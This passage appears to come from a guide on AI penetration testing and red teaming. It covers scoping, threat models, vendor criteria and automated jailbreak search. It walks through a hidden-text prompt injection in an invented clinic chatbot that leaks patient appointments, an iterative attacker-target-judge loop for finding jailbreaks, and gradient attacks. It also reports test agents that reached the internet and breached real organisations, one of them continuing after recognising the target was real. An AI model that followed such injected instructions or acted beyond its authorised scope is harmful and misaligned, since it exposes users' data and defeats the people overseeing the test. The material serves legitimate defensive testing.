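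HackerOne provides the best evidence that the names can be useful, at least within one company, because its clients can learn something about the staffing, payment and thoroughness of a test from its name. According to the company's *AI Systems Testing*, its pentest typically takes two weeks and employs one to five people, while its red teaming draws on tens or hundreds of researchers and the client pays for results. For a system that others have already tested thoroughly, the suggested payments range from $100 for a minor finding to $10,000 for a critical one. Researchers paid only for successful attacks have a reason to look for unusual ones but little reason to record which parts of the system held up, so a checklist is better for that.

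The names are less informative about what HackerOne tests. The company assigns prompt injection and data leakage to its pentest, and bias and harmful outputs to its red teaming. But the pentest also includes jailbreaks and checks for harmful content and bias, and the suggested goals for red teaming include prompt injection, data leakage and unauthorised actions. An older HackerOne brochure, *AI Red Teaming*, listed a pentest as one way to carry out red teaming, but the company now sells the pentest as a separate product.

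### What the sellers gain from the distinction

A company that sells both penetration testing and red teaming has a commercial reason to present them as different and to recommend both. Bozdemir advises companies to add red teaming to penetration testing once AI becomes central to a product or handles sensitive data, and to add a bug bounty, a standing offer of payment for reported flaws, once the AI can act through tools. HackerOne sells all three. Alice says that organisations need both penetration testing and red teaming, and Hatagale says that most regulated buyers want both over the course of a year. Redfox's article on why red-team exercises matter also offers the company's own. The advice may still be sound, since a checklist and an open search find different things.

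Combining the names can also attract customers. Praetorian's description will appeal to clients looking for either a penetration test or a red-team assessment. Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, promoted its "AI Pen Tests" by citing the call for "AI red teaming" in Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. It also presents AI penetration tests as part of a range of services that help companies meet regulatory requirements for red teaming. If a rule requires "red teaming" without strictly defining it, a vendor can offer the test it already sells.

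Each firm's choice of target also suits its business. IBM warns that testers without data-science skills may wrongly report that an AI system is safe, and advertises its own data scientists and AI researchers. SRLabs regards prompt injection as a system design problem and sells system design reviews.

### OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor

Buyers can get more neutral help from OWASP, the security non-profit. Its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026) is a guide to judging both consultants and automated tools, meant to help buyers tell meaningful adversarial testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offers. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that many buyers cannot tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts.

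The guide separates simple systems, such as chatbots and assistants that search company documents, from advanced ones, such as agents that use tools or work together. According to Help Net Security, a vendor testing a simple system should be able to attack over several turns of conversation, adopt different personas, and interfere with the documents the model retrieves. It should also repeat its attempts, because a model may refuse in one session and comply in the next. A vendor testing an advanced system should also check whether an ordinary user can get an agent to use an administrator's tools, and whether an attacker can plant instructions in the agent's stored memory that affect a later session.

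The warning signs of superficial testing are fairly easy to check:

- The vendor presents a stock library of jailbreaks as its own work.
- It claims that its product tests everything, or does so at one click.
- It examines only what the model writes and ignores the tools it calls and the actions that follow.
- It gives scores without explaining how it calculates severity or how the client could reproduce the results.

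Good signs include tests designed for the client that produce new findings, human checks of the most serious findings, and reports that connect each technical failure to its effect on the business. The guide also recommends logs detailed enough to replay an attack, a safe environment for testing destructive actions, and clear answers about data. The retailer should know, for instance, how long the vendor keeps shoppers' messages and whether it passes them to another company's model.

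A vendor that only got the retailer's chatbot to promise a refund would do poorly on these criteria, whether it called the work a penetration test or red teaming.

OWASP's guide uses "AI Red Teaming" in its title, but in a review for potential clients, *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026), usd remarks that the services the guide describes are "commonly understood as pentests in German-speaking markets", unlike classic red-team assessments. Consistent with this, SRLabs reserves "AI red teaming" for imitating a particular adversary against a whole company, to the standard of the tests that EU law requires of financial firms. Two firms' usage doesn't establish how the whole market uses the term, but a German company that orders "AI red teaming" from an American vendor should check that both mean the same thing.

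In the same review, usd criticises the guide for relying too much on automated tools, for treating AI red teaming separately from tests of the surrounding websites and infrastructure, and for dividing systems too crudely into simple and advanced. usd sells human-led tests of the whole system, so the first two criticisms favour its own service. The second is also only partly fair, since the guide does call for vendors to test tools and agents' actions.

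The complaint about simple and advanced systems is stronger. The retailer's chatbot looks simple because it answers customers and searches product pages, but it can also issue refunds, which makes it a system that acts through tools. If the retailer asked only for the tests that OWASP lists for simple systems, it could miss the attack that costs it money.

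## What is tested: the model alone or the system around it

The retailer can avoid this mistake by agreeing a scope with its testers before they start. The scope lists what they may and may not attack. It might include the chatbot's replies, the product reviews and the refund tool, and exclude the payroll server. It should also record who gave permission for each item, because a company can authorise attacks only on things it controls.

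OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) recommends setting the scope by asking what an application can do, how sensitive its data is and what its owner most fears losing. For example, if the owner has trained a custom model and fears its theft, model extraction belongs in the scope. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* says that the threat model, which states who is attacking and for what goal, sets the limits of the evaluation.

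The scope also affects how a client should read the results. The OWASP AI Exchange, an online guide to AI security, advises testers to agree in advance which parts they will test and how thoroughly, and to report whatever they left out as a finding. Without such a list, the retailer could assume the refund tool is safe because the report never mentions it.

### OWASP's layers and phases

OWASP has published two different ways of dividing up an AI system for testing. Version 1 of OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025), published in November of that year, divides it into four layers. The guide covers "trustworthiness", which is broader than security, so some of its tests involve no attacker. OWASP lists 32 tests:

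| Layer | Number of tests | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Direct and indirect prompt injection, leaks of data or instructions, agents that exceed their limits, model extraction, and faults such as bias and false statements |
| Model | 7 | Evasion, poisoned training data, poisoning of a model in use, membership inference, inversion, robustness to new data, and whether the model keeps to its intended goals |
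| Infrastructure | 6 | Tampering with suppliers' components, exhaustion of resources, plugins that overstep their boundaries, misuse of capabilities, poisoning during fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model), and theft of a model during development |
| Data | 5 | Exposure of training data, theft of data from a running system, gaps in the dataset, harmful content in it, and consent to its use |

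Only seven of the 32 tests are at the model layer. They cover four of the seven attack classes defined earlier: evasion, data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion. OWASP puts prompt injection and model extraction in the application layer, and it has no test named after jailbreaks. A company that ordered only the model-layer tests would therefore not be tested for prompt injection.

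The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, published ten months earlier, divides the work into four phases:

- Model: testers examine the model in isolation. They try to extract its parameters or training data, get past its refusals, and make it produce biased or dangerous content. They also check where the model came from, whether its files contain malware, and how well the developer protected the training data.
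- Implementation: testers try to get round the safeguards added to the model, such as standing instructions and filters. They also plant false or hostile text in the documents that the application retrieves.
- System: testers attack the other components, including servers, third-party software and access controls. They check whether the model's output can make another program run an attacker's commands, and whether someone can run up a large bill by overusing the service.
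- Runtime: testers look at what happens when people and other AI components act on the output. For example, employees might approve the chatbot's decisions without reading them.

Only the first phase tests the model alone, and even that phase includes the security of the development process. Its checklist also contains prompt injection and model extraction, which the *AI Testing Guide* puts under the application. Either choice can be justified. In model extraction, for example, an attacker copies the model by sending it many queries through an application. A contract that specifies "model-level tests" is therefore ambiguous even if it refers to OWASP, and naming the components and attacks is safer.

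OWASP has since added a *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which it lists on its page *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*. The manual has eight phases, which run from planning and scoping to repairs, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a vendor that contributed to it. The phases therefore divide the work by stage of the test, not by the part of the system being attacked. The manual was open for public comment in July 2026.

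The AI Exchange draws the boundary differently. Its chapter on testing separates conventional security testing, which it calls "pentesting" and leaves to other guides, from AI security testing, which simulates attacks to find out whether a model can withstand them. Yet the same chapter has instructions for penetration tests of AI agents, with four layers: the model's reasoning, its tools, the infrastructure, and messages between agents. For systems that retrieve documents, it gives five layers, from document intake to the finished answer.

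The chapter also has instructions for red-team exercises on both kinds of system. The penetration tests go through the layers, while the exercises often pursue a goal, such as stealing data, across several sessions, but their targets are much the same. In the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, red teams test everything from training data to office routines. Together, the two sources are good evidence that penetration testing and red teaming can't be told apart by what they test.

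Even where the AI Exchange focuses on attacks against the model, it recommends sending them through the system's own interface instead of directly to the model, so that the test includes the filters a real attacker would face. Testers should also use the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the live service.

### Who can authorise which tests

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for Gen AI Harms*, a paper from the UK communications regulator, notes that either a model's developer or a company that deploys it can lead a red-teaming exercise. But they cannot commission the same work. A developer can give testers the model's parameters, training data and access to the staff who built it, so it can commission every test at the model layer.

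A company that rents a model usually cannot let testers search the training data for poisoned examples. Membership inference is also hard to verify without knowing which records were in that data. If the company instead runs a model with downloadable parameters, it can give testers the parameters but often not the training data, which many developers do not publish.

The provider's terms also limit what a customer may try. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The 2025 version of its *Services Agreement* forbids business customers to bypass rate limits, protective measures or safety mitigations. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that breaking a provider's usage policy also breaks its terms of service, and the provider can close the account or take legal action.

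Anthropic's usage policy, as of June 2026, looks more permissive. Its rules against breaking into computers make a conditional exception for security testing of systems that the customer owns, operates or has the owner's authorisation to test. But the policy governs what customers do with Anthropic's models, so the exception mainly concerns tests that use AI. *Usage Policy Update*, which announced the rules in 2025, gives the example of finding vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. A customer should not take this as permission to attack the model itself.

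These terms leave it unclear whether some tests are allowed. Suppose a tester plants an instruction in one of the retailer's product reviews to see whether the retailer's refund tool responds. The review and the tool belong to the retailer, but the model's resistance to planted instructions might count as one of the provider's safeguards. The retailer should ask the provider for written permission. OpenAI's use of the word "unsolicited" suggests that OpenAI can agree to such tests.

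A customer that cannot test the model can ask what others have found. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives auditors separate instructions for model providers and application providers. Under its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, auditors check that independent evaluators have examined how the provider develops and runs its models. Under its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, they look for independent reviews of the parts that users see, the software behind them and the connections to other services. They also obtain existing assurance reports and check whether these covered risks specific to AI. The retailer could check any report its provider supplies in the same way, since a clean report on the provider's data centres would not cover prompt injection.

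### One chatbot, three scopes

An invented example shows how much the scope affects the findings. A clinic rents a model for its support chatbot. Patients log in and ask about appointments and tests. Search software gives the model relevant passages from a collection of letters to patients and general leaflets, some of which come from outside laboratories. The chatbot can also look up appointments and send reminders by email.

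An attacker sends the clinic a leaflet about blood tests. It contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the chatbot to email the patient's appointments to an outside address. An employee adds the leaflet to the collection without noticing the hidden text. When a patient asks whether to fast before a blood test, the software retrieves the leaflet and the model follows the hidden instruction. The email tool sends the appointments to the attacker, and the patient sees only a correct answer about fasting.

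The model's developer orders a test of the model alone. The testers give the model several hundred documents with planted instructions and find that it obeys about one in ten. They recommend further training to make it ignore such instructions. Because they know nothing about the clinic, they cannot tell whether an outsider could get a leaflet into its collection or whether its chatbot can send email. With the provider's permission, the clinic could run a smaller version of this test, but it couldn't retrain the model, so the most useful advice for the clinic might be to rent a different one.

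The clinic orders a test of the whole application, which includes the model, its instructions, the search software, the documents and the tools. The testers submit a leaflet by the usual route instead of pasting its text into the chat. As the AI Exchange recommends, they first confirm that the software retrieves the leaflet, then check whether the model obeys the instruction in it. Otherwise, if the attack failed, they would not know whether the model had resisted the instruction or never received it. They also watch the email tool, because the chatbot's reply would not reveal the attack.

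The testers use an invented patient's record and get the appointments sent to their own address. They recommend that the email tool send messages only to the address on the patient's record. The clinic has to build this limit into the tool because the same kind of attack could defeat a rule in the chatbot's instructions. To check the fix, the testers bypass the model and send the tool requests to email outside addresses. The model may still follow malicious instructions in another leaflet, but the tool will send the appointments only to the patient's address.

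This test does not cover the clinic's accounts, servers or office procedures. It also misses a fault in the search software, because the testers judge the software by the chatbot's answers, which look correct.

When the test covers the whole system, the testers query the search software directly from different patients' accounts and find that it returns letters addressed to other people. The chatbot had never quoted these letters. Under the AI Exchange's rules, the software fails even if the model does not use the letters, because it has already sent data where it should not. The testers also find that a former supplier can still upload leaflets, that staff do not check new leaflets for hidden text, and that deleted leaflets remain in the search index.

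The testers recommend checking each patient's permissions before the search returns anything, closing the supplier's account, inspecting new leaflets and removing deleted ones from the index. None of these repairs changes the model. The testers have so much to cover that they can try only a few planted instructions, so they cannot estimate how often the model follows such instructions or whether another model would do better. They are also not allowed to test the provider's servers.

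### For and against testing the model alone

The developer's test has a clear advantage because one improvement to the model can protect every application that uses it. If a thousand clinics rent the same model, its developer can make it more resistant once, whereas clinics testing separately would each find the same weakness. A company that runs a downloaded copy gets the improvement only when it installs the new version.

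Results for models are also easier to compare. Testers can send the same prompts to two models, or to two versions of one model, without accounting for differences in tools and filters. The clinic could use such a comparison to choose a model before building its chatbot.

OWASP adds that testing the model first makes the later phases more efficient. Testers can find many problems early with automated tools, then check whether the most serious ones also occur in the complete system. In one of its examples, an attacker gets the model to write an image address that contains private data, and the user's browser sends the data to the attacker when it tries to load the image. Testing the model shows whether it will write such an address, and testing the system shows whether the application blocks it. OWASP recommends defences in both the model and the application.

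The objection to testing the model alone is that the harm depends on what the application lets the model do, as with the retailer's refund tool. Such a test can understate the danger because it leaves out the tools, or overstate it because it leaves out the limits on those tools. OWASP warns that passing or failing most of an automated tool's tests does not establish whether a model is secure.

Some attacks do not depend on a weakness in the model. OWASP describes attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, that mostly exploited weak search permissions to expose sensitive data. Attackers could find badly protected files more easily by asking the assistants for them in plain language. Retraining the model would not have corrected the permissions. The AI Exchange similarly notes that many failures in systems that retrieve documents come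 from faulty configuration, which testers will miss if they only send prompts.

The objection is stronger for a company that rents its model. The clinic can repair its email tool and its search software but not the model, and the limit on the email tool works even against hidden instructions that no tester has thought of. If the clinic can afford only one test, it should test the application, as long as the testers also query the search software directly. A model developer cannot inspect every customer's tools and permissions, so it has more to gain from testing the model.

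## Whom the tester imitates and what rules apply

Besides a scope, the testers need a threat model, a description of the attacker they will imitate. The retailer could choose a shopper with an ordinary account who wants a refund for an order they intend to keep, or a criminal group that wants the whole customer database and can spend months getting it. The shopper will type into the chat window, while the group may find it easier to email an employee a link to a fake login page.

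The threat model also affects how testers judge a result, as CSET shows with two examples from real exercises. In one, attackers hide instructions to make a company's AI assistant email them private data. In the other, which CSET also calls a threat model although it involves no attacker, members of the public ask a chatbot for legal advice and may rely on a wrong answer in court. A wrong answer about contract law is a failure in the second exercise but irrelevant to the first.

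### The two classic forms

In cybersecurity, a penetration test and a red team exercise usually start from different settings. The table shows a typical version of each.

| Setting | Penetration test | Red team exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated attacker | Anyone able to exploit the target's weaknesses | A particular adversary with a goal |
| Starting knowledge | Whatever the client provides, which may include accounts and source code | Mainly what that adversary could find out |
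| Time allowed | A fixed period for working through the scope | Long enough to pursue the goal unnoticed |
| Whether the defenders know | Usually yes | Only a few managers know |
| Rules of engagement | Systems and techniques that the testers may use | The goal, forbidden actions and a contact who can stop the exercise |

These settings depend on one another. If the retailer's security staff know about the test, they can give the testers accounts and explain how the refund tool works, so the testers can spend their time looking for as many weaknesses as possible. If the staff don't know, the testers have to work more slowly to avoid setting off alarms. They may find one way in and leave the rest of the system unexamined, but the retailer learns whether anyone noticed them.

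Actual tests often mix the settings. For example, the covert tests in NIST's 2008 guide are penetration tests that the IT staff do not know about. Majumdar and colleagues describe how security testing broadened after the September 2001 attacks, from isolated penetration tests to assessments that also included entering buildings and deceiving staff. Modern red teams may do all of this, and they also run longer operations that pursue a set objective and test whether the defenders detect and respond to them.

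Both forms need written rules of engagement. According to Sinha and colleagues, these cover the scope, the threat model and the legal position, set limits to prevent accidental damage, and settle when the testers may publish their findings. The client should give legal protection to testers who act in good faith, and the testers should keep to the agreed threat model. The testers have to demonstrate a weakness and argue fairly for how serious it is, and the client has to work with them on a remedy.

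The rules should also name who will warn other affected companies. Sinha and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same weakness, and better coordination might have prevented this. If testers find a flaw in the retailer's rented model, the developer's other customers probably have it too, so the contract should specify whether the testers may report it to the developer.

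### AI red teaming in practice

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) divides AI red teaming by who or what does the work. Experts simulate sophisticated attacks or contribute knowledge of a subject such as medicine. Members of the public look for failures that experts might not think of, such as those in another language or culture. Automated tools generate large numbers of test prompts.

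Only the first of these descriptions mentions simulating an attack. People who try to make a chatbot give offensive answers may not have a particular adversary in mind, and usually no security team is trying to catch them. Many may also lack the experience to imitate a skilled attacker. *Organization Matters* covers 17 practitioners in China, more than half of whom had done this work for less than a year, though so small a group cannot represent the whole field.

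These exercises still need rules of engagement. Schwartz and colleagues recommend detailed instructions and a policy for deciding which outputs count as violations. They also want organisers to arrange psychological protection before anyone enrols, because testers may have to read violent or abusive material. In a classic penetration test, the rules mainly protect the client's systems and the testers' legal position.

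The best-documented case is the AI red team that Microsoft officially established in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team first looked for ordinary security flaws and for evasion attacks on older kinds of model. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products, and it increasingly tested for harmful content as well as security.

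The team begins by asking what harm a product could cause, then works backwards to the ways it could happen. For each operation it records the system, the "actor" whom the testers imitate, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user. The paper's five case studies include both:

- An attacker wrote malicious instructions on an image and gave it to a model that accepts pictures and text. The model usually refused such requests when the attacker typed them, but often obeyed them in the image.
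- A scammer got a language model to accept the aim of deceiving people and connected it to speech software, so that it could talk to victims.
- A distressed user told a chatbot about depression or thoughts of self-harm, in conversations of several turns.
- An average user asked an image generator for people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their sex. The testers generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled them by hand to look for bias.
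- An attacker uploaded a malicious video file to an application with an outdated video component, and could use it to reach internal resources.

The last case could have come from an ordinary penetration test, since the model had nothing to do with the weakness. The third and fourth involve no attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker does so deliberately. They complain that most AI safety research assumes hostile intent.

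None of the five cases is a secret exercise in which security staff try to detect the testers. Microsoft's red team identifies the risks, and the product teams develop the remedies. The paper also suggests that "purple teaming", in which attack and defence continue together, may be more effective than a single round of red teaming.

Where possible, the team classifies its methods using two catalogues of attack techniques, MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS. It files the conversations with the distressed user partly under "Defense Evasion", but this category was designed for attackers and does not fit well, because a person in distress is not trying to get past any defence.

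When the team does imitate an attacker, it favours simple methods, because real attackers are more likely to use them. It often combines several. In one operation, the testers used prompts in less widely used languages to discover an application's internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the model write a script to run those functions, and used the script to take private user data. Classic penetration tests typically combine weaknesses in this way.

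The paper is the team's account of its own work, and the team chose the five cases as examples. The cases show that one experienced team calls all of this "red teaming", but they don't show how often its operations imitate an attacker.

### Threat models built into tools

A team that does not choose which attacker to imitate may end up imitating the one its software was designed around. CSET examined 23 red-teaming tools and related resources. Eighteen could run tests against a model directly, and five could only assist testers, for instance by writing prompts. CSET argues that each tool has a built-in threat model, because its design limits which systems it can test and how it can attack them.

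Some tools come with a ready-made set of tests. NVIDIA's Garak, for example, focuses on prompt injection and runs many prompts quickly. CSET warns that a fixed set of prompts may miss attacks that develop over a conversation. Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets testers define more of the threat model, but they have to supply the test data and write code. A team without programmers may therefore have to accept the threat model that a tool's developers chose.

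CSET compares this with a bank that hires people to test its vault. If the bank gives them lockpicks, they will test the locks, but with personnel files they can test whether an employee will let them in. Similarly, a tool that types hostile prompts into the retailer's chat window would not imitate an attacker who hides an instruction in a product review, so the retailer could get a good score without testing the attack it was worried about.

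CSET found the tools through contacts among red teamers, so the sample may not represent the whole market. However, CSET's argument does not depend on the counts, and the retailer can apply it by asking which attacker a vendor's tool can imitate.

### Whether AI red teaming belongs to cybersecurity

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues noted in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that it was unclear how AI red teaming related to conventional red teaming. Sinha and colleagues later compared the two using an earlier literature review. The review covered 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, and recorded which stages of an engagement each paper mentioned.

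All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported any of these four stages:

- pre-engagement, when the two sides agree on goals and rules
- scanning, when testers find out which systems and services they can reach
- vulnerability analysis, when they work out which weaknesses they could exploit
- cyber exploitation, when they attack ordinary software

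The gap between the two literatures is wide, but published papers are an imperfect guide to practice. An academic who attacks a publicly available model has no client and so may have no rules to negotiate. Selecting papers about AI red teaming also naturally turns up attacks on AI. Microsoft's AI red team scanned a video application and exploited a flaw in its ordinary software, a kind of work that none of the 99 papers reported.

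Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. They argue mainly that a team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, does not imitate real attackers, who attack whichever is weaker. They also argue that extending cybersecurity's procedures for threat modelling, rules of engagement and reporting would be quicker and cheaper than inventing new ones. Cyber red teams adapted in this way to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

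Sinha and colleagues are particularly critical of jailbreak research. Researchers often leave the threat model unstated and pursue small improvements in the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. Some ignore that an attacker could find the same forbidden information with a web search. But Sinha and colleagues also want cyber red teams to learn from AI specialists, because a model's failures can be hard to predict and explain.

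CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, supports part of this argument. In *AI Red Teaming: Applying Software TEVV for AI Evaluations*, it urges AI evaluators to use what software security specialists have already learned instead of starting over. However, it places AI red teaming within the testing and evaluation of AI in general, a broader category than cyber red teaming.

Opponents reply that AI systems are fundamentally different from other software. Sinha and colleagues summarise their view as holding that AI needs its own flaw-reporting centres and bug bounties, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. In *AI Red Teaming: Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, Peterson, a marketing manager at the security vendor TrojAI, similarly argues that models can behave unpredictably, absorb biases and respond to subtle manipulation in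 ways that standard tests do not easily detect. TrojAI has a commercial interest in this distinction.

The case for merging is strong when someone is attacking a system. The attack on the retailer starts with a product review, passes through the model and ends with a payment, so two separate teams could each miss part of it. Models are unpredictable, which is a good reason to hire testers who understand them, but it does not require separate institutions. The opponents have a better point about reporting. Many model weaknesses have no known fix, so a procedure that ends with a software patch would not suit them.

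The case for merging is weaker when there is no attacker. To test how a chatbot responds to a distressed user, a team needs a psychologist more than information about criminal groups. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting a psychologist for such work, but they also call imitating adversaries the defining feature of red teaming. If that definition is right, two of Microsoft's five cases are not red teaming. Cybersecurity's rules of engagement and reporting would still be useful in those cases, but its threat models would not.

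Majumdar and colleagues object to both kinds of red teaming as practised. They think cybersecurity, and then AI, turned an exercise in critical thinking into a purely adversarial one. They propose working at two levels, testing the model and examining the system's whole life, from the first idea to its retirement. A red team would ask at the start whether the problem needs AI at all, and at the end what happens to the stored data. Lawyers, ethicists and subject specialists would work alongside the engineers.

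This could help the retailer more than a late test would. If someone had asked at the design stage whether the chatbot needed to issue refunds, the retailer might have left out the refund tool. But the proposal covers so much, including data management and monitoring, that it is hard to distinguish from good risk management in general. A buyer would have to choose a much narrower scope to order it as a test. Majumdar and colleagues do not report trying out their framework, and they acknowledge that cybersecurity practices may not transfer fully to AI.

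### When the agent under test leaves the scope

Rules of engagement are based on the assumption that testers control what happens during a test. Testers can agree to the rules and be held responsible for breaking them. But an AI agent under test also takes actions, and it may go outside the agreed scope without any tester intending it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the prompts told the models they had no internet access, but that a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth case of unauthorised access, which Muncaster reported in September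 2026 in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

Anthropic regards the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompts were wrong. The company is judging its own product, and the faulty prompts explain only part of what happened. Hamit reports that one model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while another continued after recognising that its target was probably real. Testers therefore cannot rely on an agent to notice that it has left the scope and stop.

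They cannot rely entirely on an isolated environment either. Hamit also describes OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 that models in a cybersecurity test had used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models, by contrast, already had a connection that should not have been there.

The rules for testing an agent have to cover the agent's actions as well as the testers'. Before the test, someone should check that the agent cannot reach anything outside the scope, instead of relying on a prompt that says it can't. During the test, a person should watch the agent and have the authority to stop it. The rules should also say who will contact an outside organisation if the agent reaches its systems.

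The retailer faces a smaller version of this problem. If its testers use the live refund tool, a successful attack could pay out real money or change a real customer's order. They should connect the chatbot to invented orders and a test payment account, and set a spending limit that the model cannot change.

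## How adversarial inputs are found

Testers rarely know in advance which inputs will make a model fail, so adversarial testing is largely a search. Once they know which attacker they are imitating, they decide which inputs that attacker could send and how to score the results, then look for inputs that score well. This applies to evasion, prompt injection and jailbreaks, but model extraction and membership inference need other methods.

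### Small changes to a classifier's input

The search has an exact form for classifiers. Let x be an ordinary input, such as a photograph stored as a list of numbers, and let y be its correct label. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker wants the change d that makes the loss as large as possible, but may not move any number in x by more than a small limit, e:

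maximise L(x + d, y) subject to |dᵢ| ≤ e for every i

Here dᵢ is the change to the i-th number. The limit is small enough that a person would still see the same photograph.

With white-box access, the attacker can calculate how a small change in each number in the input would affect the loss. A standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses this to change the input slightly in a way that raises the loss, pulls back any number that has gone past the limit, and repeats.

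Small changes to an input can add up to change a model's decision. Suppose a model multiplies an input's three numbers by the weights 2, −1 and 3, adds the results to get a score, and approves the input if the score is positive. An ordinary input scores 0.5, and an attacker can change each number by up to 0.1. The attacker lowers the first and third numbers by 0.1, because their weights are positive, and raises the second by 0.1, because its weight is negative. The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6, to −0.1, so the model rejects the input.

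Of the eight ways to move all three numbers up or down by the full 0.1, only this one changes the decision, so a tester who tried one at random would miss the weakness seven times out of eight. A photograph contains many thousands of numbers, so far smaller changes to each can still have a large combined effect. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this effect to explain why adversarial examples exist.

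Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly no matter which permitted change the attacker makes. Suppose the three-input model classifies 90 of 100 test inputs correctly, but 30 of those 90 have scores less than 0.6 from zero. With a limit of 0.1, the attacker can flip all 30, so the model's ordinary accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 60%.

The tester can work out the worst change exactly for this simple model, but usually has to search for it in a neural network, and the search may miss a change that works. A weak search can therefore overstate robust accuracy and make a model look safer than it is. Researchers have repeatedly overestimated robustness in this way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break defences published at leading conferences.

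### The loop of attacker, target and judge

Language models are harder to search. Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an attacker cannot change a token by a small amount. The attacker can also write completely new text, so the search may not be limited to small changes. One white-box method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), estimates which token replacements would help and tries them. Nasr and colleagues describe GCG as taking 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token string. They consider such methods unreliable and generally recommend searching over whole texts.

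The search can use a second language model to write the attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives PAIR as an early example, in which an attacker model refines its prompts against a target. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, describe the usual arrangement of attacker, target and judge. In a test of the retailer's chatbot, the loop could work like this:

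1. The tester gives the attacker model a goal, such as an unwarranted refund, along with a description of the chatbot and the results of any earlier attempts.
2. The attacker model writes one or more candidates, for example new wordings of a hostile product review.
3. A program places each candidate where a real attacker could put it, then asks the chatbot an ordinary customer's question.
4. The judge scores what happens. It can be a model that reads the reply or a program that checks whether the refund tool paid.
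5. The program stores the candidates with their scores and sends some of the best back to the attacker model.
6. The loop stops when a candidate meets the criterion of success or when the tester's budget of attempts runs out.

The score needs to show partial progress. If the judge reports only success or failure, a near miss gets the same result as a hopeless attempt, and the search becomes little better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a critic model give each attempt a score from 1 to 10 and written feedback. Their program grouped the candidates by length and diversity and kept the best in each group, so that one successful idea would not replace all the others.

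Methods also differ in what they keep from one round to the next, as *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) explains. Some keep individual prompts, and others keep an archive of varied attacks. More elaborate methods keep general strategies or whole programs for generating attacks, which testers may be able to reuse on another target.

Another option is to train the attacker model on its own results. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), this training raised the success rate of a fairly small attacker model (seven billion parameters) from 15.8% to 72.5% on AdvBench tasks when it sent single messages to GPT-4.1. In conversations of several turns, the rate rose from 27.5% to 90%.

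Srivastava and colleagues suggest using a newer model as the judge and an older one as the attacker, because newer models more often refuse to write harmful prompts. They acknowledge that this rule has exceptions. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, an advanced model at the time, to write attacks. They chose a model without safety training for their trained attacker.

The attacker model learns to get high scores from the judge, which may not be the same as causing harm. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, it raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed little about the defence. They therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

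### Fixed lists against adaptive attacks

The simplest alternative to this loop is a fixed list of prompts, also called a static test. It takes few resources to run, and the retailer could use the same list before and after a repair. But the list contains only attacks that someone has already thought of, and the developer may have trained the model to refuse them.

A test can be automated without being adaptive. For example, a program built the Chinese-language dataset JailBench by expanding 540 harmful prompts into 10,800 using known jailbreak strategies. The program searched for attacks while building the dataset, but a tester who runs the finished list does not change any prompt based on how the target model responds.

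In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) compared fixed and adapted prompts on nine models whose parameters anyone can download. AVISE is an open-source framework for building automated security tests. The researchers chose 25 scripts from a published jailbreak method that hides a harmful request inside a story told over several messages.

In the fixed version, the program sent each script's messages in order, whatever the target replied. In the adapted version, a small attacker model could rewrite every message after the first to fit the target's last reply. The researchers read all the conversations and judged an attack successful if the final answer could realistically help someone commit a crime. The table shows the number of successful attacks out of 25.

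| Target model | Fixed messages | Adapted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 16 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 7 | 21 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 1 | 11 |
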